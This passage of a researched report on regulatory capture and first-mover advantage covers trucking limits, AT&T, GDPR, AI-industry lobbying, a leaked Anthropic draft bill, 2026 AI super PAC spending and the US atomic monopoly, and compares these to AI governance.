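Technical standards can also exclude rivals while appearing neutral. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were lower where rail journeys were shorter and trucks competed more strongly. For four-wheeled trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey. But limits were also higher where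 roads were better, so the public's interest in protecting its roads seems to have mattered as well.

Regulators may depend on the industry to explain what a sensible standard would be. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast-moving technology makes this dependence worse, because lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies with an interest in the answer. Hiring can have a similar effect. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to avoid offending it, and a company that hires a former official gains contacts and knowledge. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. The hire alone is not evidence that he favoured OpenAI while in office.

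Campaign money can influence even politicians who receive none, because they may fear that a rich donor will pay for their opponent's advertisements. Companies can use that influence to seek a national law that overrides state laws. A single set of rules saves every company money, and may help small companies most because they can least afford to study fifty sets of state rules, but it also means that the leader has to persuade only one legislature.

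### AT&T and the regulators

The American telephone company AT&T used several of these methods. After its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had almost half of the country's telephones. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president that year, argued that the country needed a single telephone system, with regulation instead of competition to protect customers.

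AT&T was also buying competitors and refusing to connect many others to its long-distance lines. In 1913 the government sued it under competition law. That December, AT&T's vice-president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general offering a settlement, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without permission and let independent companies use its long-distance lines for a fee.

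The settlement was less of a defeat for AT&T than it looked, because it did not require competing local networks to connect with each other. Someone on an independent network still could not call a neighbour on AT&T's. From 1917 the government let AT&T buy a competitor if it gave up an equal number of telephones elsewhere. AT&T and the independents could then exchange territory until each had a monopoly in its own area.

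Regulators gradually accepted monopoly as normal. Most states set up commissions that controlled prices and often refused to license a second telephone company in the same town. In 1921 Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission exempt telephone mergers from competition law, and the commission approved nearly all of AT&T's requests. By the early 1930s AT&T had about four fifths of the country's telephones. The Communications Act of 1934 moved the commission's powers over telephones to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Any company, including a challenger to AT&T, now needed the FCC's permission to build interstate lines.

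Vail's public statements are good evidence of intent. It is harder to show that regulation moved away from the public interest, because competition between unconnected networks had forced many businesses to rent two telephones. In *Universal Service* (1997), the historian Milton Mueller argued that the public's wish for a single network did much to end competition. Regulators could have met that wish by making local networks connect, but few did.

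Regulators also limited what AT&T could charge, and the 1934 Act was soon followed by a long federal investigation of its business. Its protection weakened in 1969, when the FCC let a competitor, MCI, build a long-distance line. The government sued AT&T again in 1974 and broke it up ten years later. By then, AT&T had dominated the industry for about ninety years after its patents expired, with help from regulators for most of that time.

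### What European privacy law did to competition

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets researchers measure how a regulation affected large and small technology companies. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising and count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

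The researchers measured concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Four companies with 25% each give a total of 2,500. If one grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20% each, the total rises by 12% to 2,800. The actual increase of 17% came mainly from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore good evidence that a privacy law can quickly favour leaders, but weaker evidence that the advantage lasts.

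Other studies found harm to small companies and newcomers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they dealt with Europe, and found that those exposed to the law lost about 8% of their profits. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while large ones showed no significant loss.

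These results do not show that Google or Facebook captured the law. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken it before it passed, and they seem to have gained an advantage over smaller rivals from a rule they had not wanted. Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent for this reason. The law may also have been worth the harm to competition if it gave people enough privacy.

### What experts expected from AI companies

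*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024), an early study of regulatory capture in AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influenced it.

| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or deciding which issues get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
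| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the companies' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasised certain goals. The 17 interviews support few conclusions about the size of the problem, and they record opinions about influence rather than its effects. But the interviewees, who were close to AI policy, saw capture as more than a leader using strict rules to shut out competitors.

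In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models, though he said the rules should not burden small companies. A year later OpenAI opposed a California safety bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill.

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. That is still small for a company of its size, and far less than Meta spends.

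### Attempts to override state laws

States passed AI laws while Congress did not, so many in the industry wanted Congress to stop the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban, while OpenAI had asked the government for some protection from state rules.

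In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president alone cannot repeal a state's law. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state laws on the most advanced models with federal rules, whereas the 2025 ban would have put nothing in their place.

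### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had given to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

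Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

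Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators.

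Both bills would override the main state laws on advanced AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but leave child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim still thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that congressional staff had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his statement that a few offices received the draft and that it left out some of what Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz replies that a company's opening proposal can become the starting point for negotiations. Cimino has since promised to rewrite the section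 on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

### Permission to talk about slowing down

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to slow AI development could look like an agreement of that kind. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

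The leaders of all the major AI companies called that month for slower development and a federal law, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trump called the campaign a "SICK conspiracy". Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

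An antitrust exemption could help leaders if they used safety talks to divide up customers or agree on prices. If the leaders agreed only to slow down, followers could use the time to catch up, which would give the leaders a reason to ask the government to restrict followers too. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. Such guidance could specify which safety information companies may share, without protecting a wider deal between them.

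### What campaign money bought in 2026

American campaign groups called super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

The largest AI-focused PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI staff objected, Brockman later withdrew what appears to have been a second $25 million donation. A rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, Public First, supports stronger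 safeguards.

Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

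Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Senate campaign of Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost in November. Her opponent used their support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidate in a close Montana race also lost, though a Democrat it backed in Florida won. Public First also backed candidates who lost, including a Florida Republican on whom it spent about $857,000.

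These results are weak evidence about the power of AI money, because Democrats won by wide margins across the country and many of the losing candidates were Republicans. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The two networks also spent heavily on safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) explains that backing a near-certain winner may earn a politician's loyalty as well as improve a group's record. If so, some of the money could still pay off in the new Congress.

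Even so, members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's campaign groups. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires developers to test their most powerful models and get them approved. Trump would still have to sign it. Leading the Future opposes strict regulation, but an approval requirement could help its donors by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market, much as licences did for the airlines of 1938.

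### Rules that fall on the leaders

Whether an approval rule protects leaders depends mostly on which models it covers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would not have to meet them, while a company just above the revenue threshold that spent $20 million on compliance would be spending about 4% of its revenue. Leaders reach such thresholds first, so the rules may help followers for a time.

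That protection weakens if governments lower the thresholds, or if a rule requires something especially difficult for followers. For example, a company that publishes open-weight models would struggle to comply with a law requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

Other groups could also use AI regulation against the leaders. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens and who already have political influence. They might want rules that keep AI out of their fields, which would slow both leaders and followers.

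A leading country can shape rules beyond its borders, as the United States did for nuclear technology. But an American AI law does not bind Chinese developers in China. It could keep their models out of the American market, but a strict enough law could also slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up.

### Is Anthropic's draft an example of capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a definition of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers might look for it in laws that legislators have passed and courts have upheld. Congress has passed no general law on catastrophic AI risk, so the best available guide is the state laws that the draft would override. Their main purpose is to make the largest developers disclose and reduce such risks.

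The draft moves away from that purpose by stopping states from acting, setting a high bar for blocking a model and letting evaluators certify themselves. But it would also extend outside evaluation nationwide. Whether the public would gain overall is debatable, and Congress has not yet passed the draft.

Anthropic acted by writing and circulating the text, but its intent is less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had requested the work, that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. Mowshowitz thinks the company feared the government using rules against it more than it feared the government being unable to restrain developers in general. Self-protection would be a plausible motive, but the test requires evidence that Anthropic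 knowingly put its own interest above the public's.

The draft therefore fails the test for now. It is evidence of an attempt to influence the law, and it could become part of the evidence for regulatory capture if Congress adopted its weakest provisions at Anthropic's urging. Even then, it would do little to preserve Anthropic's lead, because evaluators would also compete for small developers' business, and a high bar for blocking models would protect the developers behind Anthropic as much as Anthropic itself.

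## What did the United States gain from being first to the atomic bomb?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. It tried to protect its lead by buying up uranium, patenting the technology, keeping its methods secret and proposing international rules. These efforts delayed the Soviet Union very little. Being early did bring a lasting legal privilege, but the United States shares it with four other countries, including Russia, the Soviet Union's successor.

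American officials wanted to stay ahead even before they had a working bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945) that the country would be much safer if it continued to lead. On the day of the Hiroshima announcement, Stimson said in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the government had acted early to control patents and ore. He also admitted that long-term secrecy could not remove the danger, because scientists in many countries had known the basic physics before the war.

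### Buying the world's uranium

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, or a rare form of uranium. Groves first had to find out where uranium ore was. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can also turn into bomb material. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

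The Combined Development Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, an exceptionally rich uranium mine in the Belgian Congo. *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, from December 1945, gives Groves's estimate of how much uranium the Trust's countries controlled.

| Supply | Trust countries' share | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
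| Large, lower-grade uranium deposits that could soon be mined | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade uranium deposits worth mining only if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |
| Thorium | About 65% (India and Brazil) | Not stated |

The 97% covered only what mines were producing at the time, though later accounts sometimes describe it as a share of all the world's uranium ore. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not exploit its poor ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

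Stalin disregarded them. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) reports that the main Central Asian mining enterprise dug up 18,000 tons of ore in 1946 to get 7 tons of uranium. By October 1949 it had more than 21,000 staff, and the government also used prison labour.

The Soviet Union got even more uranium from the countries its army had occupied. Foreign mines supplied 62 of the 100.8 tons it obtained in 1946. Groves had known about the old Czechoslovak mines at Jáchymov, but in August 1945 nobody knew that Saxony, across the border in the Soviet zone of Germany, had the richest deposits in Europe, according to the Historical Association. Saxony's mines had about 300 workers in 1945 and as many as 40,000 at their peak.

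In Germany, Soviet physicists also found about 100 tons of partly refined uranium oxide that the Germans had made from Congolese ore after occupying Belgium. It would have contained at most 85 tons of uranium, but the whole Soviet project needed only about 200 tons in 1946 and 1947. The Trust's purchase of the Congo's future output did not cover this ore, which had already left the country.

### A secret patent monopoly

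The Manhattan Project also tried to patent the whole field. By January 1947 its patent office had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed some 2,100 secret applications in 493 subject classes, according to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*. They covered everything "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb". The U.S. Patent Office stored the applications in a vault without examining them.

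Picker (2014) points out that no enemy willing to attack the United States would have respected its patents. He agrees with Wellerstein that the patents were probably meant to give the government control of atomic energy after the war. This worked at home. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped invent the nuclear reactor, hoped to use his patent rights to influence how the project was run. Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and he signed.

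The patents may have made the secrets less safe. The project normally told workers only what they needed to know and disguised the rest with code names, but a patent application has to explain an invention clearly. WVIA (2008) quotes Wellerstein as saying that some people came to see the files as a major security risk.

### Secrecy that cut off an ally

Congress soon replaced patents with stronger controls. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* cancelled patents that were useful only for making weapons or their nuclear material, and compensated their owners. It made a new commission the owner of all such nuclear material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred the government from exchanging information with other countries, even about industrial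 uses, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

The ban included Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In November 1945 President Truman had signed a memorandum promising Britain and Canada "full and effective cooperation". He later said he had meant basic science, not the design of plants, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Prime Minister Clement Attlee complained that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war to help the American one.

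In January 1947 a few British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb anyway. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) notes that the country could not afford it and that the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

Britain had some leverage because it was a partner in the Trust. Under a 1946 agreement it received half of all new ore, and its stocks grew far beyond its needs while American plants ran short. In January 1948 it agreed to let the United States take most of the ore, and the two countries chose nine areas in which to share information. The Act still kept the United States from sharing as much as Britain wanted.

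The most important secrets had already reached Moscow when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb in detail to Soviet intelligence the year before.

### Why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the mines, and would inspect every country. The Security Council's permanent members could not use their vetoes to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, with each stage coming only after the matching controls were in place.

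The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls later. Under the Baruch Plan, which put controls first, it would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned where Soviet factories were. Even if it had succeeded, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build a bomb.

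According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was unwilling to limit Soviet sovereignty or to lock in the American advantage even briefly. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

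The UN commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A more generous offer might not have changed this, but the United States never made one. Many American officials had come to think the country could and should keep its monopoly.

### How long Americans thought they had

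Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how American intelligence analysts changed their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb.

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
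| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports.

The analysts went wrong largely because they trusted their estimates of Soviet ore and believed in the uranium monopoly, so they dismissed good evidence that it had failed. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible large-scale use except in making uranium metal, and this much could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a programme of that size, and concluded that its programme was going badly.

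The analysts came close to the right date by another method. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just built a small test reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. The Americans had then needed 31 months to test a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The first Soviet reactor had already started on 25 December 1946, according to the Nuclear Museum. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. But the analysts treated January 1950 as the worst case and kept 1953 as their main forecast.

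### What closed the gap

Espionage is the best-known explanation for how soon the Soviet Union got the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, so Soviet scientists did not have to risk a failed design. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which would mean espionage saved two or three years at most. The Soviet Union's 1951 test of a better bomb of its own design supports his estimate.

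Published information helped too. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, a long technical history of the project that described several ways of making bomb material but left out the details of the weapon. Hiroshima had already revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not been sure of when they spent $2 billion on the project.

But the Soviet Union could not use a stolen design without plutonium, which it could not make without uranium. Until the end of 1946, Soviet mines supplied less than half of what even the first small reactor needed. The first large reactor did not work properly until the autumn of 1948, less than a year before the test. The supply of material therefore probably determined how fast the programme moved, and Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, agrees that the shortage delayed it in the first years after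 the war. The Trust may have gained the United States some months by keeping Congolese ore from the Soviet Union.

The American lead over the Soviet Union barely changed between the first reactor and the first bomb test. The first Soviet reactor started four years and three weeks after the American one, and the first Soviet bomb test came four years and six weeks after the American one. Espionage and captured ore helped the Soviet Union keep pace, while a ruined economy and poor ore slowed it down. A less determined country would have fallen further behind because it would not have spent so much on such poor ore.

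### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to stop other countries from building the bomb. Groves argued in a January 1946 memorandum that a realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the United States might have built up its arsenal and threatened to strike any country that started a nuclear programme, or might have offered to give up its monopoly in return for a strong world government.

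For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to carry out such a threat with confidence. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored in parts, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. American intelligence also did not know where many of the Soviet plants were.

In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviets had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War and had kept fighting. Their army could also have overrun much of western Europe in response, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

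Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. NSC 68, a major review of American strategy in April 1950, argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. When the navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace that August, the White House disowned his speech. Truman then said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Mistaken forecasts also made waiting seem safer, since officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had no reason to force a crisis in 1948.

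The monopoly did not give the United States much control over Soviet behaviour either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. American bombs may have deterred an invasion of western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

After 1949 the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union, about 300 to perhaps five in 1950. That lead lasted into the 1970s, but it mattered less every year because the Soviet Union only needed enough bombs to make an attack on it too dangerous.

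### A privilege for the first five

The most durable advantage of being early came from a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, the five must help others with peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

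China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off, so it has the same legal status under the treaty as the United States. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

Most other countries accepted this unequal bargain because they were safer if their neighbours could not build a bomb either. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. The treaty only partly explains this, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own.

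The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot physically stop a country from building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But the treaty has lasted more than fifty years, far longer than the ore monopoly or the secrecy. The United States could not have secured such a treaty alone in 1946. It succeeded in the 1960s partly because the Soviet Union had the bomb by then and also wanted to keep other countries from getting one.

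### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) use the Baruch Plan to draw lessons for governing technologies such as AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They find that radical proposals for international control can win serious support, although some supporters may be cynical. An AI leader that offered to share control only after its rivals had stopped would face the same objection as the Baruch Plan did.

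The physical side of AI also resembles the early nuclear industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments guard advanced AI chips as they guard bomb material. Groves's mistake is a warning for estimates of how many chips China can make, which will be too low if they assume that China will build only profitable factories.

But AI models are much easier to copy than bombs. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed four years to produce the plutonium. A thief who copied a finished AI model would have the product itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

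Companies, rather than governments, lead in AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of the country's bomb material, whereas today's AI developers own their models and sell access to them. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have to take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, as it had with the bomb. Government control would make secrecy easier to enforce but might also frighten rivals into a crash programme of their own.

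The last difference, that AI could speed up its own development, could help the leader most. An atomic bomb does not help its owner design the next one, so the Soviet Union's task got no harder while it was behind. It caught up in four years, before the United States had enough bombs to defeat it. If AI did speed up its own development, a much shorter lead might be enough, although a follower that stole the leader's model would start with the same automated researchers.
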